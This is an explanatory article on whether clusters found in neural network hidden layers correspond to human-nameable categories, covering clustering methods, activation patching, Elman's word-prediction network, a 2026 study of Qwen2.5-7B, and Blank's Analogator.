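# Do clusters in a neural network's hidden layers match categories people can name?

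## What it means for a cluster to have a name

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. Engineers choose the number of layers and the training procedure, but nobody specifies what a hidden layer should respond to. That develops as training adjusts the network's internal settings. When researchers record a hidden layer's output for thousands of inputs, the outputs often fall into groups, or clusters. For example, the outputs for photographs of dogs may be close to each other and farther from those for photographs of trucks. Some clusters match a category that people have a word for, while others look just as distinct but have members with nothing in common that anyone can identify. How often clusters match named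 categories, and what a match means, depends on how researchers looked for the clusters and what they counted as a name.

### From an input to an activation vector

A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For example, suppose a layer of two ReLU units receives the input (3, 1). The first unit, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias, produces 3 − 1 = 2. The second, with weights 0.5 and 2 and a bias of −1, produces 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5. The layer's outputs for one input form its activation vector, here (2, 2.5), which is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

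The activations of two units give a point on a sheet of paper. A layer with 4,096 units gives a point in 4,096 dimensions, but distance works as it does on paper. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. If two inputs have points close together, the layer responds to them in nearly the same way.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector, and each layer adds something to it. Within a layer, an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a second module transforms each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the running total as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. A sentence of 20 tokens in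 a model of 30 layers yields 600 activation vectors, counting one per token after each layer. Readers need to know which of those vectors the researchers collected to interpret a claim about clusters in a language model.

### Finding groups

A cluster is a group of activation vectors that lie closer to each other than to the rest, as found by a stated algorithm. The algorithm has to be stated because each one defines a group differently, and there is no neutral definition.

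The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. The user chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k provisional centres. It then alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, called the cluster's centroid. Here is a run with k = 2 on six points, with A and B as deliberately poor starting centres.

| Point | Squared distance to (1, 1) | Squared distance to (1, 2) | Group, round 1 | Squared distance to (1.5, 1) | Squared distance to (6.5, 6.75) | Group, round 2 |
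|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 63.31 | 1 |
| B (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 | 52.81 | 1 |
| C (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 53.31 | 1 |
| D (8, 8) | 98 | 85 | 2 | 91.25 | 3.81 | 2 |
| E (8, 9) | 113 | 98 | 2 | 106.25 | 7.31 | 2 |
| F (9, 8) | 113 | 100 | 2 | 105.25 | 7.81 | 2 |

In round 1, B is grouped with D, E and F. The centroid of A and C is (1.5, 1), and the centroid of the other four is (6.5, 6.75). B is far closer to the first centroid, so it moves to group 1. The centroids then move to (1.33, 1.33) and (8.33, 8.33), no point changes group again, and the run stops. K-means reduces the sum of squared distances from each point to its own centroid, which fell from 72.25 after the first round to 2.67 at the end. This sum never rises, so the algorithm always stops, though sometimes at a poor answer. To guard against that, people usually run it several times from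 different starting centres.

Six points evenly spaced in a row, at (1, 1), (2, 1) and so on up to (6, 1), form no groups. With k = 2 and starting centres at the two ends, k-means still splits them into the left three and the right three. If the starting centres are the two leftmost points instead, the third point ends up exactly halfway between the centroids, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines which group it joins. With k = 3, k-means can return three pairs.

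Quality scores are of limited help, because data without groups can also score fairly well. The silhouette score compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The best possible score is 1, and scores near zero mean that the groups overlap. The six points in the table score 0.89, but the evenly spaced row scores 0.51 even though it has no groups. Any such score needs to be compared with the one the same algorithm gets on points scattered without groups.

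Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until one remains. Under Ward's criterion, it picks the merger that least increases the sum of squares, the same quantity that k-means reduces. Merging clusters of sizes m and n increases that sum by mn/(m + n) times the squared distance between their centroids. On the six points in the table, the five mergers add 0.5, 0.5, 0.83, 0.83 and then 147. The large final increase is good evidence that the data contained two groups. On the evenly spaced row, the increases are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4 and 12 if ties are broken by merging the leftmost pair. Stopping at two clusters there gives a group of four and a group of two, which differs from the k-means division. Ward's method returns a tree of all the mergers, and someone still has to decide where to cut it.

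Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. It does not sort the points into groups. Researchers usually plot the points along the first two or three directions. For the six points in the table, the first direction runs diagonally and accounts for 98.7 per cent of the variation, so plotting them along that direction alone shows the gap.

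Variation is a poor guide to importance, though. If two long, thin clouds of points lie side by side like pencils, the first component runs along their length, and a plot of that component alone puts one cloud on top of the other. A gap in a PCA plot is a real gap among the plotted points, since flattening can only bring points closer together, but the absence of a gap shows very little. Barez and colleagues add that much of the interesting information in activation vectors depends on context and does not show up as overall variance, and that PCA forces its directions to be at right angles even though the underlying properties may well overlap. In one benchmark they cite, PCA did worse than most of the alternatives at detecting concepts.

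### Four questions inside one

A cluster could correspond to a category in at least four senses, and it can do so in one sense but not the others.

A cluster may have a name in the sense that it matches a label from an existing set. This is the easiest version to measure. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained image classifiers on broad classes only. They then used Ward's method to cluster the activation vectors within each broad class and compared the clusters with finer labels not used in training. One of their measures was purity, the fraction of items that have the most common label in their cluster. If one cluster holds eight spaniels and two terriers and another holds seven terriers and three spaniels, purity is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Purity has a weakness: putting every photograph in its own cluster gives a perfect score of 1.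 Their other measure, adjusted mutual information, measures how much a photograph's cluster reveals about its label beyond what would be expected by chance.

A bad score on such a test may only mean that nobody had made the right labels. Nguyen and Kornblith describe an earlier study in which researchers ran k-means on the activation vectors of a network trained on chest X-rays. Within the class "pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), the researchers found a large cluster of patients with chest drains. The dataset had no class for drains, but any radiologist could easily name the group. The cluster mattered because a drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, so a network that detects drains is of no use for diagnosis.

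A different question is whether people can recognise new members of a cluster, which is called coherence. To test it, researchers show someone a handful of examples and ask which of several new items belong with them. People can succeed without putting the pattern into words, just as most people can pick out a friend's handwriting but would struggle to say how. Coherence can therefore differ from describability, which is how well people sort members from non-members using only a short description.

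A cluster is unnamed if nobody has yet found a short description that lets a person pick out its members. This depends on the search as well as the cluster, so an unnamed cluster can gain a name when a specialist looks at it or when someone tries a more general or more specific description. Barez and colleagues warn that a label such as "borzoi detector" partly reflects the choices of whoever wrote it, and that several descriptions may fit the same evidence. A proposed name is worth little until other people have used it to sort new items.

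The remaining question is whether the network uses the grouping, and here it does not help to look harder at the members. Information can be present in a hidden layer without affecting anything downstream. The standard test is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation vector during a run and sees how the output changes. Barez and colleagues write the effect as a difference:

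effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement)

M is a single number computed from the output, such as the score of one answer minus the score of another. Suppose, with invented figures, that the X-ray network scores pneumothorax 4 points higher than "healthy" on a scan with a drain, so M is 4. The researcher runs the scan again, but replaces the vector at one hidden layer with the one recorded from a scan without a drain, then computes the later layers as usual. If M drops to 1, the effect is 3, and something in that layer affects the answer.

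The second scan may differ from the first in the patient's age, the camera and the state of the lung. The substituted vector carries all of these differences, so a change in the output doesn't show which one mattered. A sharper test swaps vectors within a cluster as well as between clusters. If the output depends on cluster membership, it should stay nearly the same when the substitute comes from the same cluster and change when it comes from another. Causal scrubbing uses this idea: it replaces activations with those from inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. A swap that has no effect is not conclusive either, because networks often have several routes to the same output and another route may take over.

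An obvious name for a cluster doesn't show that the network uses it, though people often assume so without noticing. Barez and colleagues list this among the standard errors of the field, since a coherent interpretation of a feature (a direction in activation space treated as one unit of what the network represents) doesn't prove that later computation depends on it. It is just as tempting, and just as wrong, to assume that a cluster nobody can interpret can't drive the output.

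### Why a cluster may lack a name

A nameless cluster may be a product of the clustering algorithm, as the evenly spaced row shows. This can happen with real data if k is too large or the points have no gaps. One check is to train the network again and see whether the same groups return. Nguyen and Kornblith did this with image classifiers. Clusters from separate training runs matched the finer classes about equally well, but which photographs were grouped together mostly differed from run to run. Ward's method involves no randomness, so the differences must come from the networks. Each network may have had its own real groups, or the points may have been spaced so evenly that small differences in training moved the boundaries. Either way, it would be rash to conclude much from a nameless cluster seen in only one run.

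A cluster may also combine several properties that each have a name. Distance in activation space depends on all the dimensions, so photographs might end up together because they show dogs, were taken indoors and are underexposed. If k is too small, two unrelated groups may also share a centroid because no other is nearer. Similarly, single units often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. According to one hypothesis that Barez and colleagues discuss, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. The members of a mixed cluster are hard to make sense of together, but the remedy is to split the cluster, either with a larger k or with a tool such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each vector from a few features out of a large learned set.

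The most interesting case is a real cluster that recurs across many inputs and that people have no word for. This is hard to establish because the evidence is mostly negative. The investigator has to show that the cluster still appears after retraining and with other algorithms, that it does not break up into familiar parts, and that people who know the material well have tried and failed to describe it. Radiologists or chess players may also have a name for something the general public does not, so "outside human vocabulary" means outside the vocabulary of the people who were asked.

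Finally, a hidden layer may have structure without any categories. Suppose it arranges photographs by brightness, in one unbroken line from dark to light. K-means, if set to find five groups, will divide the line into five pieces. People shown the middle piece will rightly find it hard to describe, since brightness doesn't change abruptly at its edges. They need a name for the quantity instead. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models represent some concepts as low-dimensional curved surfaces in activation space, and clustering divides those in the same way. This case differs from the row of meaningless points because an investigator who finds the brightness axis can say exactly where any new photograph will fall, and has explained the layer better than five labels could.

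### Two expectations

There are two views about whether training will produce categories that people can name. One is that networks trained on human data will form human categories, because people wrote the text and chose the labels, and learning the distinctions they drew helps a network predict that data. The other is that a network may not form human categories, because training rewards correct outputs, and any internal grouping that produces them will do, whether or not a person could make sense of it.

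The image experiments give some support to each. When Nguyen and Kornblith trained on broad classes that follow a natural hierarchy, the clusters matched the finer human classes better than chance, but still poorly. When they instead assigned the finer classes to broad classes at random, so that each broad class held visually unrelated things, the match improved greatly. They suggest that the simplest way to recognise such a mixed class is to learn separate features for each of its parts. If so, clusters match the human subclasses well when separating those subclasses helps with the task, and only weakly otherwise.

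A related idea is that models trained independently on similar tasks come to represent things in similar ways. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for recurring patterns of computation across models, but less for similar representations, because results from similarity measures have proved fragile. Even strong convergence would bear on the first expectation only indirectly, since networks could share a way of grouping things that differs from the way people group them.

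In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different instances or contexts. "A dog" and "the colour red" qualify, but people need not be able to interpret or describe a concept for it to count as one. An unnamed cluster could therefore count as a concept if it recurs in new contexts, though a group produced by an arbitrary choice of k may not recur. The survey is not entirely consistent, because its introduction of the term "feature" ties it to concepts that humans can interpret. Many researchers use the term for directions that nobody has named.

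Barez and colleagues also say that most interpretability research concentrates on concepts people readily understand, and that identifying the others, where they matter to a model's computation, "remains underexplored". This limits what a count of successes can show. A researcher who starts from a list of labels will find either human categories or nothing, so a published collection of well-named clusters may reflect how people searched as much as what the networks contain. The two expectations can also both be true, since one is that networks will mostly form clusters people can name, and the other is only that they don't have to. A single nameless cluster that survived every check would establish the second without refuting the first.

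## Clusters that matched grammar: Elman's word-prediction network and a 2026 repeat

Evidence that networks can form human categories without being given them dates from the 1980s. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to produce the right relative, such as Penelope for Christopher and "wife". Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no clue that any two people were alike. These 24 units fed only six hidden units, and Hinton worked out from the weights what each of the six responded to.

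After the network was trained on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, one unit distinguished the English from the Italians. Another coded generation, with an intermediate output for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. None coded sex, though a person describing the family would probably mention it early. According to Hinton, this is because every relationship on the list already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so knowing the sex of the first person didn't help. On the four facts left out of training, one run got all four right and another got three. *Learning to See Analogies* (Blank, 1997) later adapted the same family trees for a network that makes analogies.

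### Elman's experiment

In Hinton's network, single units represented categories. Four years later, in *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) looked for groups among whole activation vectors. He used a simple recurrent network, which handles sequences with an extra set of units called context units. After each word, the program copies the hidden layer's activations into the context units. The hidden layer then receives that copy along with the next word, so its activation vector depends on both the current word and the words before it.

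A program wrote 10,000 training sentences of two or three words, such as "girl eat bread" and "boy move", by filling in templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun" from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. The sentences ran together without breaks, 27,354 words in all. Each word's code was 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 in a position unique to that word. Any two codes therefore differed by the same amount and gave no hint of grammar or meaning. The network had 150 hidden units and was trained only to predict the next word. It went through the text six times.

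The next word is partly random, so no network could predict it correctly every time. The best possible output gives each word its true probability of coming next. Elman calculated those probabilities from the text and compared them with the network's output. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean the proportions matched perfectly.

Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and recorded the hidden vector at every word. He averaged each word's vectors, which left one vector for each of the 29 words, and ran a hierarchical clustering on them. The tree separated verbs from nouns. It divided the verbs into those that need an object, those that never take one and those that can do either. It divided the nouns into animate and inanimate, and then into smaller groups.

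| Noun group in the tree | Members | Where the matching template class can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | man, woman, boy, girl | First, before any class of verb; last, after verbs like "chase", or as a predator's meal |
| Small animals | mouse, cat, dog | First, before "eat" and verbs like "chase" or "move"; last, in the same places as humans |
| Large animals | lion, monster, dragon | First only, before "eat" and verbs like "smash" |
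| Other objects | car, book, rock | First, before verbs like "move"; last, after verbs like "see" or "move" |
| Food | sandwich, cookie, bread | Last only, after "eat" |
| Breakables | plate, glass | Last only, after verbs like "smash" |

### Why prediction groups words

The training procedure, backpropagation, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the prediction error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Only one input unit is on at a time, so the only input weights that change are those for the current word. When two words are followed by the same words in the same proportions, as "man" and "woman" are here, the errors after each are the same on average over thousands of sentences. Their weights therefore get much the same adjustments, and their hidden vectors become more similar. Words with different followers develop different vectors because the output layer has to turn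 those vectors into different predictions.

This is only a tendency. The network has 150 hidden units and 31 output units, so hidden vectors can differ in at least 119 independent directions without changing the prediction. A network could therefore predict just as well with the hidden vectors for "man" and "woman" far apart.

If this account is right, a cluster should match a named category when people have a word for a difference that affects what comes next. Grammar is the most favourable case because grammarians classify words largely by where they can appear in a sentence. A category that doesn't affect the prediction should be missing from the clusters, as people's sex was in Hinton's network. Elman's templates treat "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" alike, so any branch that separated the men from the women would be an accident. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in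 *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, found the same dependence on prediction when they trained Elman's type of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. The clusters encoded the path taken through the grammar to the extent that it affected what could come next.

An unnamed cluster should appear when words differ in what follows them but no word names that difference. Elman's tree contains something close to this. He describes "car", "book" and "rock" as nouns that appeared as subjects of "agent-less active verbs", as in "rock move". He could describe them this way because he knew the sentence templates, and someone who saw only the three words would be unlikely to arrive at the same description.

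The name "large animals" is doubtful in a different way. The template class behind the group is called aggressive nouns, and its members stood out in the text because they eat people and smash plates. Both names fit "lion", "monster" and "dragon", but only "large animals" fits a cow. If the sentences about cows were realistic, the network would presumably place "cow" with "mouse" and "cat".

Most of the clusters were easy to name because the program that generated the text chose words by class, and the tree recovered those classes. Elman showed that a network can recover them from word order alone, which was far from obvious in 1990, but the experiment couldn't show whether ordinary text would produce groups this tidy.

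### How much of the tree came from training

Prediction doesn't easily explain why the tree separates food from breakables. In the templates, both appear only at the end of a sentence, and the next sentence is chosen at random, so the best prediction after "cookie" is the same as after "plate". The separation probably comes from the preceding words. "Cookie" always follows "eat", and the context units carry a trace of "eat" into the hidden vector.

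In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's objection that this could happen without any learning. Even in a network with random weights, the context units hold a trace of "eat" when "cookie" or "bread" arrives. Averaging over thousands of occurrences would bring out that shared trace and place food words close together. Elman responded by clustering all the individual vectors. Every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch, and the upper part of the tree stayed the same. This shows that averaging didn't create the groups, but it doesn't show that training produced them, because the individual vectors contain the same traces.

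Elman also replaced "man" throughout a new set of sentences with "zog", a word the network had never received, without training the network further. "Zog" appeared where "man" had been in the tree. He compares this to a person guessing the meaning of a new word from its surroundings. The result also shows how far the preceding words alone can determine a word's position, since the network had not learned what follows "zog".

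A comparison with an untrained network is missing. According to *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, when the starting weights are small, the clusters that exist before training already correspond to useful contexts for prediction, so researchers should always compare a trained network with models extracted before training. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén report that researchers were surprised to find structured activations in untrained networks for language. Small weights make the influence of older inputs fade quickly, so the last few words mostly determine the hidden vector. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* argues that cluster analysis of recurrent networks isn't justified at all.

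Part of Elman's tree is harder to explain without training. Perception verbs such as "smell" and intransitive verbs such as "sleep" both follow human nouns, so the preceding word can't separate them. They differ in whether an object comes next, and the verb branch divides by that difference. This part of the tree is the best evidence that learning to predict created a grammatical category, although an untrained control would still have been worth running.

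### A repeat on a modern language model

A study posted on an online forum in 2026 revisited Elman's question using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. Its author ran 50,000 documents, each cut off at 512 tokens, through the model and recorded the layer-20 activation vector for every token except the first, which gave about 25 million vectors. The author then subtracted the average vector and scaled the results to equal length, so that the vectors differed only in direction. K-means on a random million of them produced 64 clusters, which the author repeatedly split in two until there were 2,048. Each occurrence of a token kept its own vector, so Plate's worry about averaging over a word's contexts doesn't apply.

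Many of the clusters were easy to label. The first 64 included adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster divided into physical things and social or abstract ones. The physical nouns then divided into objects and spaces, and the others into concepts and groups. Among the smallest clusters, one held "in" after a verb, another held "in" in medical text, and another held "in" at the start of a sentence. Nobody had built these categories into the documents, so the repeat avoids the main weakness of Elman's corpus.

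Other splits had no clear meaning. When the verb cluster divided, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared in both halves. In other cases, a split isolated a single word.

The author tested the clusters with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. In each of 500 trials, the judge received two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token marked in each snippet. One set came from a single cluster, while the other took one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. The judge had to pick the set that came from a single cluster, and guessing would succeed half the time. It was right about 97 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent for features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer.

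The gap between 97 and 79 is weak evidence about which method finds better categories. The judge saw the 20 best examples of each cluster or feature, but these came from pools of very different sizes. The 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates each on average, so the judge saw roughly the top 0.01 per cent. The autoencoder's 65,536 features had about 39 candidates each, so the judge saw about half of them, including many weak examples. The study's author suggests this difference as an explanation. Splitting the same total among 2,048 clusters would still leave about 5,000 candidates each, and the judge would see the top 0.4 per cent. A fair comparison would draw examples at random from each cluster and feature.

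The 97 per cent is also easier to reach than it sounds. If all 20 snippets in one set mark the token "in" and the marked token varies in the other set, the choice is obvious. A program that grouped tokens by spelling, without a neural network, would probably do very well on the same test. The test also measures only how coherent each cluster is near its centre. Nobody tried to sort new snippets using the author's labels, so a cluster containing half of the verbs could pass even if nobody could say how they differ from the other half.

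The author used activation patching to test whether the model uses the clusters. At the last token of a prompt, the author replaced the layer-20 vector with one that pointed towards a chosen cluster's centroid and was as far from the overall average as the original. One prompt ended in "import java", which the model normally continued with the name of a Java library from the "java" family. When the author patched in the centroid of a cluster whose typical member is the token "org" in such library names, the model continued with a library from the "org" family. The other prompt broke off mid-sentence at "was". With the centroid for full stops patched in, the model produced a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

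These examples show that replacing a real vector with an average of many can change the output in the expected way. They don't show that the boundaries between clusters affect the model's computation, because the patch replaced the whole vector, and the vector of any single "org" token might have had the same effect. Swaps within a cluster would have helped to settle this, as would a success rate over many prompts. Both examples also used clusters with obvious names, so the causal role of the puzzling ones remains untested.

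### Groups that depend on the heaviest feature

The Qwen study reports one clustering of one model, so it doesn't show which clusters would return on a second run. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this for a related method. The method reads activation vectors one at a time. If a vector is close enough to an existing exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. Exemplars never move, and the method stops when a whole batch of vectors produces no new ones. The user sets the distance threshold, and the data then determine the number of regions.

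The regions depend on the order of the data, because whichever vector arrives first becomes the exemplar. Rumbelow ran the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with the same data in five different orders, and matched up the regions from each pair of runs. A simple score predicted fairly well which regions would return:

score = log₁₀(number of members × c²)

c measures how closely the members agree in direction, where 1 is perfect agreement. A region with 1,000 members and c = 0.5 scores 2.4, while one with five members and c = 0.9 scores 0.6. For the top fifth of regions by this score, the average directions of matched regions had a cosine of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth. Anyone trying to name regions can therefore set the least stable ones aside first. However, the test only reordered the data for one trained model, so it doesn't show whether a retrained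 model would form the same regions.

Rumbelow also compared the regions with the features of a sparse autoencoder for the same layer, using the tokens that scored highest on each. With 203 regions, about one in five strongly matched a feature, and with 20,295 regions, about one in ten did. Two reasonable methods therefore mostly found different units in the same layer, so a list of names for one set wouldn't work for the other.

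For each of the benchmark's 500 named concepts, Rumbelow used labelled texts to choose the best of 5,796 regions, then tested that region on new texts. A text that contained the concept scored higher than one that didn't 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent for the autoencoder's features chosen the same way. But a classifier that only counted words, trained on labelled texts, reached 93.1 per cent, so much of the task can be done from vocabulary alone. Because the benchmark starts with names and one region is chosen for each, it can test at most 500 regions, and more than nine in ten are never tested for whether they have a name.

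Rumbelow's account of what a region contains helps explain why so many clusters look like words. Suppose each activation vector is a weighted sum of features. Two vectors are close when they share their heaviest features, so coarse regions group vectors that share the heaviest one. For colour words, that feature might be the colour, so French and English words for the same colour would be grouped together. Finer regions would separate the languages, and still finer ones the grammatical roles. No region would contain all the words with a given grammatical role, because role would only divide words that already shared a colour and a language. A label based on what a region's members have in common would still be the colour.

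The Qwen clusters for "in" fit this pattern, since they share the word and differ by context. The two halves of the verb cluster may fit it too. Both contain the same common verbs, so a label based on the words can't distinguish them, but they may differ in some minor feature of the surrounding text. The split may also be an arbitrary cut through evenly spread vectors. Rumbelow suggests asking a language model what differs between neighbouring regions, or subtracting a region's neighbours from it before interpreting what remains, but leaves both for future work.

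## The Analogator: clear clusters at the first step, undescribed ones at the second

The Analogator is a neural network that Blank built for a 1997 doctoral dissertation at Indiana University. It learns to make analogies from solved examples and works through each problem in two steps. Its hidden layer forms two clusters with an obvious name at step 1, but Blank couldn't describe the clusters that form in the same layer at step 2.

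### Finding the same part of a different letter

The clusters come from a task in which someone marks part of one letter "a", the source, and the network has to pick out the corresponding part of a differently shaped "a", the target. The letters come from Letter Spirit, a project by Douglas Hofstadter and colleagues on the automatic design of typefaces. Blank used 229 of them, redrew each as a picture of 153 pixels, and divided each by hand into a brim and a body. The brim is the overhang at the top, and the body is the rest, mostly the loop. Where the two parts touch, the shared pixel belongs to both. In some letters it was unclear where the brim ended, so he picked a spot.

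The same pixels can form the brim of one "a" and part of the body of another, so the network has to use the whole letter, not just a pixel's height, to assign each pixel to a part.

The input and output layers each have two banks of 153 units, and the hidden layer has 153 units.

| | First input bank | Second input bank | First output bank | Second output bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Source letter | Marked part of the source | Marked part of the source | Rest of the source |
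| Step 2 | Target letter | Hidden vector from step 1 | Corresponding part of the target | Rest of the target |

Between the steps, the program copies the hidden vector into the second input bank, much as Elman's program copied the hidden layer into the context units. The target is unmarked, so only this copied vector can indicate which part the network should find.

For training, Blank paired each letter, as a source with its brim marked, with three other letters chosen at random. He then did the same with the body marked, which made 1,374 problems in all. Backpropagation adjusted the weights after each step. Training stopped once 99 per cent of the output pixels were correct, which took an average of 6.7 passes through the problems over 17 runs. Most pixels in these pictures are off, so a network that left every output off would already score about 89 per cent, which makes 99 per cent less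 impressive than it sounds.

The test used each of ten new letters as the target twice, once with the brim as the answer and once with the body. The networks averaged 133 pixel errors over the 20 problems, or between six and seven per problem, nearly all at step 2. Blank considers this a substantial amount of error because the average test letter has only 34 pixels on.

The networks seldom chose the wrong part, however. Choosing the body instead of the brim would put every pixel of the letter in the wrong output bank. Each pixel would count as two errors, one where it was missing and one where it shouldn't have been, so a letter of average size, with 34 pixels, would produce 68 errors. Two such mistakes would produce 136, more than the networks made on all 20 problems. The copied vector must therefore carry the information about which part to find, and step 2 must use it.

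Blank also trained an ordinary network that received the source, the marked part and the target all at once. It learned more slowly and made about 171 errors on the same test. Passing everything about the source through a single hidden vector evidently did not hurt performance, and Blank could examine that vector to see what the network had taken from the source.

### Brim and body at step 1

Blank ran PCA on the hidden vectors from step 1 and plotted the first two components. Sources with the brim marked and sources with the body marked formed two groups, which the first component alone separated. He points out that he never gave the network a code for "brim" or "body", and that this distinction is all that step 2 needs from the source. The vectors must also hold much more information, since the network has to output the exact pixels of both parts at step 1. He concludes that this additional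 information lies in the 151 dimensions that the plot leaves out.

The split at step 1 is weak evidence of learning, because the inputs already fall into two groups before training. At this step, the second input bank contains only the marked part. The letters all had a fixed position on the grid, and a brim rarely came down as low as the body, so marking the brim mostly turns on upper pixels and marking the body mostly turns on lower ones. A hidden layer with random weights would probably keep the two groups apart. Parts of Elman's tree have the same problem. PCA on an untrained Analogator would show how much of the split came from training, but Blank doesn't report trying it.

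Step 1 also requires almost no knowledge of the letter "a", because the network can copy the marked part into one output bank and fill the other by subtracting that part from the whole letter.

The test results show that step 2 uses the difference between brim and body, but they don't show that it uses the first principal component, because the same information could also be present in other dimensions. To find out, a researcher could take the vector from a source with its brim marked, change only its value on the first component to one typical of a marked body, and run step 2. The network would be relying on the first component if it now picked out the target's body, and on other dimensions if it still picked out the brim.

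### English and Italian at step 1

Blank found a second pair of clusters that people can name when he gave the Analogator problems based on Hinton's two family trees. Each source is a pair of related people with one of them marked. If the source is Victoria and her mother Penelope, with Victoria marked, and the target is Angela and her father Pierro, the correct answer is Angela, because she is the daughter. The network never receives the word "daughter" or the name of any other relationship. It trained on 1,000 of the 1,008 problems and then solved the other eight.

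In a plot of the first two components at step 1, the English people formed one cluster and the Italians another. Blank counts these among the "useful concepts" that the network developed. They are useful at step 1, where the network has to reproduce both people, who always come from the same family. But the analogy doesn't depend on nationality. If the source were an Italian daughter and her mother, the answer for Angela and Pierro would still be Angela. Step 2 depends on which side of the relationship the marked person is on, and the plot doesn't show where the vector holds that information. So the plot alone doesn't explain how the network made the analogy, even though both clusters are easy to name.

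### What Blank reported about step 2

Blank describes step 2 of the letter task in only a few sentences. He writes that there are clusters but that "they do not reflect easily describable categories". He adds that they depend partly on the target letter and partly on the hidden vector from step 1, and that "not much more can be said". He does not plot the clusters, count them, list their members or name the method that found them. He thanks two colleagues for clustering software he used extensively, so he may have looked at a tree like Elman's as well as principal components.

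This makes it hard to judge how puzzling the clusters were. Clusters that are not "easily describable" might still have a long or awkward description. Only one person is known to have looked for one, and a type designer might have had better words for the shapes of letters. Earlier in the dissertation, Blank says clusters in a hidden layer "presumably reflect abstractions and categorizations discovered by the network". Step 2 tested that presumption, and he left the outcome open.

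Blank promised to return to the issue in Chapter 7, the conclusion, but the chapter never mentions the clusters. It discusses a more general conflict between two goals of modeling the mind, which are to explain a mental ability in terms people can understand and to build something that has the ability. He argues that a model can achieve either without the other, and says that in designing the Analogator he "completely ignored" the goal of explaining analogy through easily understood representations. That may be why he didn't pursue the clusters, but it can't explain why they were so much clearer at step 1 than at step 2, since he ignored that goal in designing both steps.

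### Two factors in one cluster

The most likely explanation is that step 2 has to apply a fact from step 1 to a particular letter, so its hidden vectors have to vary with both. The only fact it needs from step 1 is whether the marked part was the brim or the body.

In an invented example, the source has either its brim or its body marked, the targets come in three shapes, and problems of the same type produce nearly the same hidden vector at step 2. The vectors then form six clusters. The table gives two possible sets of positions for them.

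| Marked part of source | Shape of target | Position if the two factors add | Position with one unit per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brim | Round | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Body | Round | (0, 4) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Brim | Square | (5, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Body | Square | (5, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Brim | Slanted | (10, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Body | Slanted | (10, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

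No single word identifies any of these clusters. "Brim" fits three of them and "round" fits two, so each cluster needs a two-part description, such as "brim marked, round target".

In the third column, the shape of the target sets the first number and the marked part sets the second. The first principal component is then the shape, which accounts for 81 per cent of the variation, and the marked part accounts for the other 19 per cent. Ward's method, with one point for each cluster, first merges the brim and body clusters for each shape, because they are closest. That leaves three clusters, one per shape, and the next merger joins two of the shapes. So no level of the tree has the clear split seen at step 1, with one cluster for brim and one for body, even though a straight line halfway between 0 and 4 on the second number would separate them perfectly.

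The real network can't work entirely in this way. Take a pixel that belongs to the brim of letter A and to the body of letter B. The output bank for the corresponding part should include it when the network is looking for the brim of A or the body of B, and leave it out in the other two cases. An output unit counts as on if s, its weighted sum plus bias, is above zero. If the marked part and the target letter each made a separate contribution to the hidden vector, and the two simply added, then the sums would have to satisfy

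s(brim, A) + s(body, B) = s(brim, B) + s(body, A)

because each side contains the same four contributions. But the left side has to be positive, since the pixel should be on in both cases, and the right side has to be zero or less. The two sides can't be equal. A network that gets such pixels right must therefore have something in its hidden layer that responds to particular combinations of part and letter. Step 1 doesn't need this, because copying and subtracting are enough.

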